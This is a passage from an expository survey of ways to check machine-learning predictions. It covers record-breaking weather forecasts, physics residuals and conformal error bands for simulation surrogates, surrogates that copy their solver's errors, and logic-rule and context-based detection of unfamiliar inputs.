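A test that is easier to run uses weather records broken after a model's training period. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked up the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each place and calendar month. In 2020, heat broke these records 162,751 times, cold 32,991 times and wind 53,345 times, counting each grid point and time separately.

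Most of the AI models tested were more accurate than HRES, the European weather centre's main physics-based forecast, over all the weather of 2020. But HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather for almost all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors also grew nearly in proportion to how far the weather went past the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. The tree model's shortfall grows in the same way as it gets colder.

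However, choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. A forecaster who predicts a heatwave every day will look excellent if we check only the days with heatwaves. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated one comparison on cases where the forecasts themselves exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected that the two kinds of forecast had different aims. The AI models in the earlier study learned to minimise squared error, so each forecast approximates the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates just one of them. Suppose that tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38 °C or 42 °C, and the local record is 41 °C. The average is 40 °C, so the AI model would never forecast a record, even if it had learned the odds perfectly. A single simulation would forecast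 a record half the time.

This explains why the AI models forecast too few records but does not fully explain their larger errors. On days that reach 42 °C, a forecast of the average is always 2 degrees too low. A simulation that produced either outcome at random would be exactly right half the time and 4 degrees too low otherwise, giving it a larger root-mean-square error of 2.8 degrees. HRES probably had some other advantage too, such as its finer grid.

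Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing sets of about 50 to 60 forecasts per occasion, which give a probability for each outcome. They tested two newer AI models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, against the European centre's physics-based set on heat over land in 2022. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext2 improved this score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%, compared with 14% for a standard statistical correction of the physics-based forecasts.

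Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, while 9% to 21% were hotter than every AI forecast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all the physics-based forecasts issued 12 and 36 hours earlier, but the AI models gave a substantial probability to temperatures near it. Someone who treated the physics-based system as the expert and flagged the AI forecasts for disagreeing with it would have flagged the better forecast.

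Even the list of records depended on the dataset. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the European centre's own analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The newer AI models did clearly better when the researchers used the centre's analysis as the truth, but results were mixed when they used ERA5. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models' Brier scores for records were 7% to 19% better.

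So the claim that AI models forecast record heat worse than physics-based ones no longer holds for the newer models, at least for the one year tested. This does not conflict with the finding about hidden cyclones, because a temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in hotter places, and global training data includes many such days. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out failures on events unlike anything in the training data.

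### When one input cannot move alone

Changing a single input can create a situation that never occurs. Real warming also changes humidity, wind and rainfall, so a network that fails when only the temperature is raised might still work well on real hot days. Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge that this could explain part of their result.

Their study also shows how much the choice of inputs matters. Each network received daily weather and fixed descriptions of a basin, such as its average temperature and the share of precipitation that falls as snow. In the main test, the researchers left these descriptions at their old values. When they updated them to match the warming, the Great Lakes networks predicted more flow than before at 15% to 40% of the basins, which is the wrong direction. The network trained on 531 basins was much more stable.

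One solution is to take all the inputs from a climate model, so that they change together realistically. But this makes it harder to work out which input caused a strange prediction and for an expert to say what the prediction should have been.

Varying one input at a time can also miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Cold may raise gas use much more on windy days if the building is draughty, but testers who start from a calm day and vary only the temperature can't tell whether the model has learned this. They can repeat the procedure from many starting cases and vary inputs in pairs. A model with 17 inputs, like the intensive care model, has 136 pairs. Trying 10 values of each input in a pair takes 13,600 predictions per starting case, which is easy for a computer, but an expert would have to know how each pair should affect the prediction.

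In some conditions, nobody knows even the direction of the effect. Wi and Steinschneider tested how warming affects low river flows using the Priestley–Taylor formula. Two of the process-based models mostly predicted increases, while the third predicted a decrease about as large as the one the neural networks predicted. Without an agreed answer, the test can't show whether the networks are wrong, only that neither the records nor current theory gives a firm reason to believe them.

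## Can the laws of physics show where a prediction is wrong?

The tests with rivers and storms needed someone to say what the prediction should have been. In much of physics and engineering, nobody can do that without running a slow simulation. But experts know equations that every correct answer must satisfy, and a computer can measure how far a prediction is from satisfying them.

Suppose a model predicts that a flat's boiler is supplying 10 kilowatts of heat, that 7 kilowatts are escaping through the walls and windows, and that the air and furniture are taking up 2 kilowatts as they warm. Energy cannot disappear, so the heat supplied must equal the heat lost plus the heat stored. The amount by which the prediction breaks this rule is its physics residual:

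residual = 10 − 7 − 2 = 1 kilowatt

At least one of the three numbers must be wrong, and we can tell this without measuring anything. But a residual of zero does not show that a prediction is right. If the model had predicted 20, 14 and 6 kilowatts, the residual would be zero even if the true figures were half as large.

### Checking the air around a wing

Engineers often use surrogates, fast models that imitate slow simulators, to try out many designs. *NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) computes physics residuals for surrogates that predict airflow around a wing's cross-section. It uses a public set of about 1,000 simulated flows, 800 for training and 200 for testing. The original solver took about 25 minutes per flow on 16 processor cores, while the whole NeuroForge system takes about five seconds.

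At each point of a 128-by-128 grid, the surrogate predicts the air's velocity along the x-axis (u) and the y-axis (v), its pressure, and the extra friction from turbulence. One of the laws concerns mass. Air at these speeds hardly compresses, so as much air must enter any small region as leaves it:

mass residual = ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

The first term is the rate at which u changes along the x-axis, and the second is the rate at which v changes along the y-axis. The computer estimates both from neighbouring grid points. Suppose the points are 1 centimetre apart. The velocity u is 50 metres per second at the point to the left and 52 at the point to the right, while v is 3 at the point below and 1.5 at the point above. Then

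mass residual = (52 − 50) ÷ 0.02 + (1.5 − 3) ÷ 0.02 = 100 − 75 = 25 per second

More air leaves this spot than enters it, so the prediction is wrong somewhere nearby.

Two more residuals apply Newton's second law along each axis. For the x-axis, the formula is

momentum residual = u ∂u/∂x + v ∂u/∂y + ∂p/∂x − ν∇²u

The first two terms are the air's acceleration as it moves. The third is the push from differences in pressure (p is pressure divided by density), and the last is friction, including the part due to turbulence. The researchers combined the residuals at each point and averaged them over the flow to get one score per prediction. This takes about a millisecond.

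### How well does the residual rank predictions?

Nobody knows in advance how large a residual must be to matter. Jabbary and Ghanavati therefore tested whether predictions with larger residuals also had larger errors. They ranked the test flows by residual and by error (the distance from the solver's answer), then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order. For their strongest surrogate, the correlation averaged 0.61 over five training runs and was never below 0.51. It was 0.40 for a much weaker surrogate and 0.85 for one with a different design. That last surrogate's errors varied widely in size, which makes them easier to rank.

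The residual also worked on a second dataset, of smooth flows around circles, squares and similar shapes. The correlation averaged 0.77, although the researchers had excluded the largest shapes from the training data. But when they trained the weaker surrogate on some wing angles and tested it on others, the correlation dropped to 0.31.

They write that the residual shows where a prediction is wrong, but it is better at showing which predictions are wrong. Within one flow, the point-by-point correlation between residual and error was only about 0.2. Averaging over blocks of 16 by 16 points raised it to about 0.3.

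Larger residuals do not always go with larger errors. *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier* (Chin, 2026) reports a correlation between the two of 0.28 for flow through a porous material, close to zero for a loaded beam, and negative for heat conduction, where larger residuals went with smaller errors.

Residuals from different conditions may not be comparable either. Polanska, Gopakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning*, warn that changing a coefficient, such as a fluid's viscosity, changes how much error a given residual represents. They used residuals to choose which simulations to run next to train a surrogate. To make the residuals comparable, they divided each one by the residual of a real simulation under the most similar conditions. Choosing simulations this way produced more accurate surrogates than choosing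 at random, and did about as well as the best existing method, which uses no physics.

### From a ranking to an error band

A ranking does not say how large an error might be. For that, Jabbary and Ghanavati used split-conformal prediction, a general method that takes some cases with known answers and uses them to put a band around new predictions. For a band that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, the steps are:

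1. Set aside some cases that played no part in training. They used 100 of the 200 test flows.
2. For each case, divide the size of the error by a rough estimate of the prediction's uncertainty. They trained five copies of the surrogate and used the spread of the five predictions.
3. Sort the resulting scores from smallest to largest. If there are n scores, take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, and call it q.
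4. Extend the band by q × spread on either side of each new prediction.

With 19 scores, the rule sets q to the 18th smallest, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If a new case comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so it has at least an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of being no larger than q. This holds for any model, even if the uncertainty estimate is poor.

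For air pressure, q was 2.35, so where the five predictions had a spread of 10 units, the band extended 23.5 units either way. These bands contained the solver's answer 91.5% of the time. When the researchers redrew the calibration cases 20 times, the average was 89.9%.

A poor uncertainty estimate makes the band less useful but no less reliable. The researchers also tried an estimate that needs less computation, which repeats a prediction with random parts of a single network switched off. For the strong surrogate, the spread of these predictions was almost zero, and q was above a billion. The bands still contained about 90% of the answers, but they had nearly the same width everywhere, so they could not show which predictions were bad.

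Chin used the residual to set the width:

half-width = q × (1 + λ × |residual|)

Here λ controls how much the residual matters. The bands contained about 90% of the answers in all the problems tested, including heat conduction, where they tended to be wider in places with smaller errors. Good coverage is therefore no evidence that the residual predicts error well.

The 90% is also an average, so the bands could contain 99% of the answers for easy flows and far fewer for difficult ones. The guarantee no longer holds when new cases come from a different source than the calibration cases. But when Jabbary and Ghanavati tested a surrogate at new air speeds and wing angles, the bands still contained 90% to 94% of the answers, because the spread grew along with the errors.

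Chin found a case where coverage fell sharply when one surrogate supplied the input to another. The first predicted temperature, and the second used it to predict how a solid part deforms. The second surrogate's bands contained 84.9% of the answers when it was given true temperatures, but 26.7% when it was given predicted ones, which were off by about 7% on average. An earlier test with random noise of the same size had suggested a much smaller loss, but real errors cluster in particular places and reduce coverage more.

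### Rejecting the least trustworthy predictions

An engineer may only need to know which predictions to send back to the slow solver. Jabbary and Ghanavati tested this use by averaging the five surrogates' predictions and trying to pick out the tenth of the 200 flows where this average was least accurate. The residual had an AUC of 0.87, the spread of the five predictions had 0.89, and the two combined had 0.91.

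They then rejected the 10% of flows with the worst combined scores. This lowered the average error from 0.40% to 0.35%, which is 91% of the reduction they could have achieved by rejecting the flows with the largest true errors. Using the residual alone achieved 67% of that reduction. The gain is small in absolute terms because the surrogates were already accurate.

Adding the residual to the spread raised the AUC by only 0.011. With just 20 flows in the worst tenth, that gain could easily be due to chance. The residual's advantage is speed, since running five surrogates takes about ten seconds per flow.

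### Why a lower residual can mean a worse prediction

If a large residual is a sign of a bad prediction, it seems natural to adjust the prediction until the residual shrinks. Jabbary and Ghanavati conclude that this does not work for their flows. They trained a second network to move the weaker surrogate's output towards the solver's answer, and applied it repeatedly:

| Corrections | Squared error in u | Residual |
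|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.92 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 0.62 |

The first three corrections made the prediction more accurate but its residual about five times as large. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of minimising the residual, because the network's corrections were meant to improve accuracy and the residual changed as a side effect.

The proposed explanation is a residual floor. On this grid, even the solver's own answer has an average residual of 0.19, because the grid is too coarse for the thin layer of slow air beside the wing and the formula leaves out a term for how turbulence varies from place to place. Air flowing straight ahead at a constant speed, as if there were no wing, has a residual of exactly zero, because nothing changes from one point to the next. Minimising the residual would therefore favour a flow with no wing over the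 right answer. In 160 of the 200 test flows, a trained surrogate's prediction already had a lower residual than the solver's answer.

For small errors, they write the relationship as

residual ≈ floor + L × error

where L describes how strongly the residual responds to an error. Suppose the prediction is a single number, the floor is 0.2 and L is 1. An error of 5 gives a residual of 5.2, and an error of 1 gives 1.2. The right answer gives 0.2, but an error of −0.2 gives zero. Large errors still produce large residuals, which is why the ranking works. Close to the right answer the floor matters more, and the lowest residual belongs to a wrong answer.

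The straight flow still scored lower than the solver's answer (0.07 compared with 0.19) when the researchers added a penalty to the formula for air moving at the wing's surface, where it should be stationary. On the coarse grid, even the solver's answer has moving air next to the wing.

Some errors don't change the residual, however large they are. The momentum formula contains only differences in pressure, so adding 500 units to the pressure everywhere leaves the residual the same. Some errors in the predicted turbulence have no effect either. The calculation also skips the points right beside the wing, where errors tend to be largest.

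The residual can still be useful for rejecting corrections. In another test, the researchers accepted a correction only if it did not raise the residual, and otherwise halved it up to four times. They could apply at least part of the correction to 99.8% of the flows, and this reduced the error in 89.3% of them, by a median of 5.8%. A network trained on the solver's answers produced the correction, and the residual only limited its size.

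### How large an error can a small residual hide?

Even without a floor, a small residual can accompany a large error. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers*, analyse equations whose true solution has a residual of about zero. For a linear equation,

residual = A × error

where A is a matrix. A matrix magnifies errors in some directions more than in others, and its smallest singular value, σ_min, is the lowest of these magnifications. It follows that

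size of error ≤ size of residual ÷ σ_min

This limit is a standard result, and some error always reaches it. Jiang and colleagues use this fact to explain why methods that minimise residuals can give inaccurate answers. For nonlinear equations, they prove that some error is at least half as large as the limit, provided the residual is small enough.

The matrix diag(1, 0.001) multiplies the first part of an error by 1 and the second part by 0.001, so its smallest singular value is 0.001.

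| Error | Size of error | Residual | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | (0.01, 0) | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | (0, 0.01) | 0.01 |

An error of 10 and an error of 0.01 both leave a residual of 0.01. An error of 10 is the largest the limit allows for that residual, since 0.01 ÷ 0.001 = 10. Someone who ranked these predictions by residual would reject the one with an error of 1 and keep the one with an error of 10. If the smallest singular value is zero, as with the uniform change in pressure, the residual sets no limit on the error.

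The residual still ranked the wing flows fairly well, probably because a trained surrogate's large errors usually have some part that affects the residual.

Jiang and colleagues also found that minimising the residual can make a prediction less accurate. They tested PINO, an existing surrogate that a user can tune on each new case until its residual is very low. On a turbulent flow, tuning cut the mean squared residual from 3.49 to 0.048 but raised the error from 8% to 21%. Their own method gives a network the residual as an input and trains it to reduce the error. Its residual was higher than the tuned PINO's, at 0.25, but its error was 0.8%.

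In other tests, tuning reduced the error, so minimising the residual can help, though not reliably. Tuning reduced PINO's error from 31% to 5% when the turbulent flow had a different viscosity than in training, and from 3.6% to 1.2% on a milder flow.

The two studies had different results on whether a correcting network benefits from the residual as an input. Jiang and colleagues' network stopped improving when they replaced the residual with zeros, but the same change made Jabbary and Ghanavati's network slightly better in all five training runs. The floor may explain the difference, if the true solutions in Jiang and colleagues' problems have much smaller residuals.

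### A guarantee about residuals

Split-conformal calibration normally needs cases with known answers, which take a long time to produce when the simulator is slow. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid the need for known answers by calibrating the residual. They run the surrogate on many starting conditions and find the value that about 90% of the residuals stay below. The prediction for a new starting condition from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of a residual below that value.

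The method was applied to surrogate models of plasma, the hot gas inside a fusion reactor. One of these surrogates is about a million times faster than the solver it imitates, so engineers can use it to try many reactor settings and run the solver only for those whose residuals are too high.

The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee covers residuals, not physical quantities such as temperature. Converting a limit on the residual into a limit on the physical error is difficult because a small residual can allow a large error. In the matrix example, a residual of at most 0.01 allows an error of up to 10. The limit also depends on the surrogate's predictions, so a bad surrogate gets a loose limit and about 90% of its predictions still pass. A surrogate that always predicted air flowing straight ahead would have a limit of zero, and every prediction would pass.

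### Conservation and consistency over time

Other checks use simpler consequences of physical laws. *PDECheck* (Shikhman, 2026) describes software that runs several of them on a surrogate. One tests whether the total amount of a substance changes only through what flows in or out and what a known source adds. Another tests consistency over time. For example, predicting two hours ahead in one step should give the same result as predicting one hour ahead and then another hour from there.

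To see what these checks catch, Shikhman took an exact solution for a substance that drifts and spreads, and planted four faults in it:

| Planted fault | Prediction error | Mass imbalance | Inconsistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever changes | 7.3% | 0 | 0 |
| The clock runs fast | 0.9% | 0 | 0.4% |
| The substance spreads too fast | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Extra substance appears | 7.9% | 3.8% | 0 |

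A model that returns its input unchanged passes both checks, because it conserves the substance and gives the same result in one step or two. A model that spreads the substance too fast also passes, because its predictions would be correct for a substance that does spread that fast. Another check compares how the model and the true solution respond to a small change in the starting state. This check detected both faults, but it did not detect the extra substance, and it requires the true solution.

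Training a surrogate to pass a check does not necessarily improve its forecasts. Shikhman trained surrogates of a drifting wave to be consistent over time. This cut their inconsistency from 0.23% to 0.16%, but their error rose from 0.89% to 1.03% in forecasts four times as long as the training period.

Adding a physics residual to the training objective worked better, reducing the error of single-step predictions for all three equations tested. But for the wing flows, when Jabbary and Ghanavati removed the residual from the weaker surrogate's training, its squared error in u fell from 3.48 to 2.00, although its error in surface pressure doubled. Shikhman's equations are simple enough for a computer to calculate their residuals very accurately, so those residuals probably have almost no floor.

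### Surrogates that copy their solver's mistakes

For the wing flows, "error" meant the difference from the solver's answer. But a solver is approximate too, because it divides space and time into small steps, and each method of doing this has characteristic errors. In *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, Patel (2026) tested whether surrogates learn those errors along with the physics.

The test used a wave that moves at a constant speed without changing shape, so the exact answer is known. A solver called upwind makes such waves shrink. At Patel's settings, each step multiplies a wave's height by

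cos(180° ÷ number of grid points per wavelength)

A wave four grid points long keeps 71% of its height after one step and 3% after ten. Another solver, Crank–Nicolson, preserves the height but makes short waves lag. Patel trained identical networks on each solver's output and on exact answers. The table shows averages for short waves after one step, with the lag in radians (a full cycle is about 6.28).

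| Training data | Height kept by the data | Height kept by the network | Lag in the data | Lag in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwind | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Crank–Nicolson | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Exact | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0 | 0.025 |

The networks copied their solvers almost perfectly. The gap between the two networks was more than 99.8% of what complete copying would produce. Patel used two solvers because neural networks tend to blur short waves whatever they are trained on, so the network itself could have caused the shrinking, though blurring does not explain the lag.

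The networks might also have copied the solvers because they could not represent the exact motion. To test this, Patel repeated the experiment with another type of network, which learned the exact motion almost perfectly from exact data. When trained on a solver's output, this network copied the solver just as closely. On a harder, nonlinear equation, a surrogate trained on upwind data was about 5 times closer to its own solver than to a more accurate one, and a surrogate trained on data from a different solver was about 27 times closer.

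Further training on 25 exact examples was enough to remove the copied error for the wave, although the network's other errors remained. Patel studied only one-dimensional problems. Patel also notes that a surrogate can in principle be more accurate than the solver whose output it was trained on.

A network can closely match held-back data from the solver it was trained on and still be physically inaccurate, because that data contains the same errors as the training data. For example, upwind solvers wrongly shrink waves, so a network that copies this error scores better on their data than one that predicts the waves correctly.

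A physics residual can miss the copied error too. The upwind solver's output exactly satisfies the upwind version of the equation, so a perfect copy of that output would have a residual of zero when calculated with that version. To find the error, a reviewer would need a more accurate version of the equation, a known exact solution or measurements of a real wave.

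## How can written rules detect an unfamiliar input?

A computer can use written rules to check a model's labels even when no equation describes what a photograph should contain. For example, traffic law requires a stop sign to be red and have eight sides. If a model labels a blue disc as a stop sign, the computer can detect that the label conflicts with the rule without knowing what the object really is.

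### Checking a traffic sign

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, built a detector of this kind for German traffic signs. Three separate neural networks process each image. One predicts the type of sign, one its colour and one its shape. A program then checks the three answers against written rules such as

if type = stop sign, then colour = red and shape = octagon

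Sign type, colour and shape can combine in 1,720 ways, and the rules allow only 43 of these, one for each type of sign. The detector rejects any image with a forbidden combination. An image with an allowed combination gets an outlier score that depends on the networks' uncertainty.

One of the test images did not show a traffic sign. The first network labelled it "priority road" with 100% confidence, so a check on confidence would have accepted it. The other two networks classified it as red and square. A priority road sign should be a yellow square, so the detector rejected the image, and an engineer could see which rule the image had broken.

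The researchers also tested rules about the colours of 33 fruits and rules about primates taken from an existing hierarchy of concepts (a gibbon is an ape, and no ape is a monkey). The table shows how well each method separated familiar from unfamiliar images, measured by AUC.

| Method | Signs | Fruit | Primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of one network | 0.990 | 0.964 | 0.950 |
| Average confidence of all networks | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.959 |
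| Rules alone | 0.861 | 0.746 | 0.739 |
| Rules and average confidence | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.922 |
| Best standard detector | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

For signs and fruit, most of the improvement over a single network's confidence came from using several networks. The rules added less than 0.001 for signs and 0.003 for fruit, and they made the result worse for primates.

The primate detector used eight networks, and a mistake by any of them could make a familiar image break a rule. Of the familiar images that the rules rejected, 46.8% had been assigned the wrong species, compared with 18.6% of all familiar images. A broken rule is therefore also a sign of model error. But the test measured only the detection of unfamiliar images, so rejecting a misclassified familiar image lowered the score.

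### Giving each rule a weight

Strict rules suit traffic signs, which have legally fixed designs. Most rules about the world have exceptions. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) gave each rule a weight. A Markov logic network assigns every combination of features a probability:

probability = e^(sum of the weights of the rules it obeys) ÷ Z

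Z is the same for every combination and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The computer fits the weights to familiar images, so a rule that those images almost always satisfy tends to get a large weight.

The rule that a stop sign is an octagon had a weight of about 4.89. Suppose two combinations obey all the same rules except this one. Z and the other weights cancel out, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

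e^4.89 ≈ 133

Breaking the rule therefore makes a combination about 133 times less probable among familiar images, other things equal. The odds that an image that breaks the rule is unfamiliar also depend on how common unfamiliar images are and how often they break the rule, so they need not be 133 to 1.

Z is slow to calculate and does not affect the ranking of images, so the researchers leave it out and use

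rule score = −(sum of the weights of the rules obeyed)

A higher score means a stranger image, and breaking the stop-sign rule adds 4.89. The rule score is then multiplied by the share of familiar images that an ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rates as at least as strange as the image being tested.

Suppose the weights add up to 10. An image that satisfies every rule and looks typical, with a share of 0.5, scores −10 × 0.5 = −5. An equally typical image that breaks the stop-sign rule scores −5.11 × 0.5, or about −2.6. For an image that looks very strange, with a share of 0.01, breaking the rule changes the score only from −0.1 to about −0.05. The rules therefore change the score most for images that the ordinary detector would accept.

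The researchers tested this on traffic signs and on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces labelled with attributes such as "young" or "wearing lipstick". The unfamiliar images came from eight sources and included pictures of places and wildlife as well as random noise. The researchers combined the rules with eight existing detectors. Three use a network's output scores (confidence, energy, ensemble), three compare an image's features with those of training images (SHE, ViM, Mahalanobis), and two first adjust the network's internal values (DICE, ReAct).

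| Detector | Signs, alone | Signs, with rules | Faces, alone | Faces, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Energy | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.452 | 0.739 |
| DICE | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.468 | 0.750 |
| ReAct | 0.969 | 0.991 | 0.448 | 0.721 |
| SHE | 0.841 | 0.950 | 0.398 | 0.715 |
| Ensemble | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.834 | 0.904 |
| ViM | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.918 |
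| Mahalanobis | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.951 | 0.960 |

Every detector improved when combined with the weighted rules. The largest gains were on faces, for five detectors that had been worse than guessing. But the rules alone had an AUC of 0.841 on faces, higher than all five combinations. The best detector, Mahalanobis, gained only 0.009.

The weights themselves made a large difference on faces. Strict rules combined with the ensemble reached only 0.545, compared with 0.904 for weighted rules.

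### Writing rules or searching for them

The researchers wrote the rules for traffic signs by hand. They did not have to label the colour or shape of the sign in any image, because regulations set both for each type of sign. No such regulations exist for faces, so they had a computer search for rules.

The search considered 702 candidates built from 14 attributes. It added one rule at a time, refitted the weights, and kept the rule only if it raised the AUC by at least 0.01 on a mixture of faces and photographs of textures. Five rules survived:

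- The person is young.
- Anyone with heavy makeup has grey hair.
- Anyone wearing lipstick has grey hair.
- Anyone wearing lipstick has no beard.
- Anyone who is not male has no beard.

The two rules about grey hair are false, but they can still be useful because a rule's weight can be negative. Breaking a rule with a negative weight makes an image look more ordinary. A rule can therefore help separate faces from textures even if an expert would not believe it. Without the minimum gain of 0.01, the search kept 40 rules and worked less well on new images.

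The rules also depended on which unfamiliar images the search used. The researchers repeated the search with each of their other image sets and tested the resulting rules on the remaining sets. Most of these rules improved the Mahalanobis detector, but those found using one kind of random noise made it worse. This is a serious limitation, since nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs a model will receive.

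A searched rule is also a less independent check than a written one, because it comes partly from the same images as the model. If those images misrepresent the world, the rule may too.

### How rule checks fail

The program applies the rules to the networks' answers, which may be wrong, especially for an unfamiliar image. Wrong answers can help detection because they may form a combination that the rules forbid. If the three traffic-sign networks guessed at random, only one image in 40 would get an allowed combination (43 out of 1,720). But the AUC of 0.861 for the rules alone implies that about a quarter of the unfamiliar images passed. The networks' mistakes seem to agree more often than they would by chance, perhaps because a red, roughly octagonal object is also likely to be labelled a stop sign.

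Separate networks reduce this problem. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier made the three networks share most of their internal structure, the AUC of the strict rules alone fell from 0.862 to 0.477.

In *Position*, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) describe the same weakness in systems that solve Sudoku puzzles. One network solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data, but only 3.2% when the number of given digits changed. Another system used a network only to read the digits, then solved the puzzle using a program with the rules built in. Its solutions always obeyed the rules, but could still be wrong if the network misread a digit.

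In *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) tried to make rule checks less dependent on accurate recognition. A simple check multiplies the probabilities of the recognised features as if they were independent. If a network gives a 90% chance that a video shows a baby and a 20% chance that an adult is watching, the check calculates the chance of a baby with no adult watching as 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

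They instead trained a network to predict directly whether a rule holds. Their training data contained no broken rules, so they constructed some by combining the internal features of two videos, such as one with a baby and one in which no adult is watching a baby. On everyday videos, where individual features were recognized poorly, the AUC for finding broken rules rose from 0.490 with the simple check to 0.724. Without the constructed examples, the network learned to predict that every rule held, and the AUC was 0.500.

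Rules cannot detect an unfamiliar input that breaks none of them, even with perfect recognition. One image in the traffic-sign test looked like a blue disc but was not a sign. The type network labelled it "keep left", and a keep-left sign should be a blue disc, so the image passed. Kirchheim and colleagues added a fourth network, trained on other unfamiliar images to tell signs from everything else. This raised the AUC from 0.9985 to 0.9994, but the fourth network also classified the blue disc as a sign.

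A genuine input can also break a rule. Some women have beards, and Kirchheim and Ortmeier warn that their rule that people with beards are men could build discrimination into a system. Giving the rule a weight makes the penalty less absolute than a strict rule, and a reviewer who reads the rule can reduce its weight or delete it. But if the training data contains few bearded women, the fitted weight will still be large. Adding more strict rules makes this problem worse, because each new rule can only increase the number of rejected inputs.

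### Learning which objects belong together

Writing a rule for every possible combination of objects in a street or kitchen would be impractical. Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, trained a model to learn the usual combinations from ordinary photographs of 80 kinds of object. It makes one prediction about an object from its appearance alone and another that takes account of the objects around it, including their sizes and positions. It then measures the disagreement:

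discrepancy = sum over all labels of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two predictions assign to a label. Suppose the first prediction is 0.9 for "elephant" and 0.1 for "sofa", while the second is 0.1 for "elephant" and 0.9 for "sofa" because the object is in a living room. The discrepancy is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. It would be zero if the predictions agreed.

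The researchers tested the method by pasting objects into about 106,000 photographs. Some objects were in unusual places, such as animals indoors, and others were two to five times their normal size. The AUC was 0.980 when the system received the true position and label of every object. It fell to 0.897 when the system had to predict the labels, and to 0.771 when it also had to find the objects. *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (Roy, Cobb and colleagues, 2022) reports the AUC of 0.980 without mentioning that it depends on true positions and labels. On computer-generated rooms, the AUC was 0.709 with true labels and 0.587 with predicted ones.

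The pasted photographs may also be too easy to detect. A simple detector that treated low confidence as suspicious had an AUC of 0.043, so treating high confidence as suspicious instead would give 0.957. This suggests that the pasted objects differed from the others in some way besides being out of place. The test also counted food outdoors as out of context, although people sometimes eat outdoors.

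Object recognition depends on context, which makes unusual scenes harder to detect. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie et al., 2026) found that current vision models scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower when objects appeared with unusual neighbours. In one test with generated images, one model identified 98% of the main objects when they appeared alone, but 67% when they appeared with objects never seen with them in the training data. People's rate fell only from 98.3% to 97.3%. If a model mistakes an elephant in a living room for a sofa because of the setting, a context monitor may not flag the scene, since a sofa is expected there.

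Training on images with pasted objects reduced the model's drop from 31 points to 4. This makes recognition more reliable but does not show whether an unusual scene is real.

### Checks written as ordinary code

Engineers were already using simpler rule checks, such as the short programs described in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020). Each program examines a model's inputs and outputs and returns a number showing how serious a suspected error is. One flags a car that disappears from a video and reappears almost at once. Another flags three vehicles that overlap in an impossible way, and a third flags objects that a laser sensor detects but a camera does not. A medical check uses a guideline that an irregular heart rhythm must last at least 30 seconds before it counts as atrial fibrillation. It flags a model that switches to another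 diagnosis and back within that time.

These checks look for model errors, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. The researchers examined 50 random flags from each of six checks and found that 88% to 100% involved a real error in the model's output. Some of these errors were among the model's most confident predictions, so a confidence check would have missed them. The percentages don't measure how many errors the six checks missed.

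A fatal crash in 2018 shows why inconsistent classifications matter. Roy and colleagues report that an Uber self-driving car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other. After each change, the system ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. A check for rapidly changing labels could have flagged the problem, although the car would still have needed a safe way to respond.

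The flags can also help improve a model. On one traffic video, using the checks to help choose which images to label cut the number of labels needed to reach a target accuracy by 40%, compared with choosing at random or by the model's uncertainty. The checks could also suggest corrections, for example by filling in a missing car from the frames before and after. Training on these corrections raised a standard detection score from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels.

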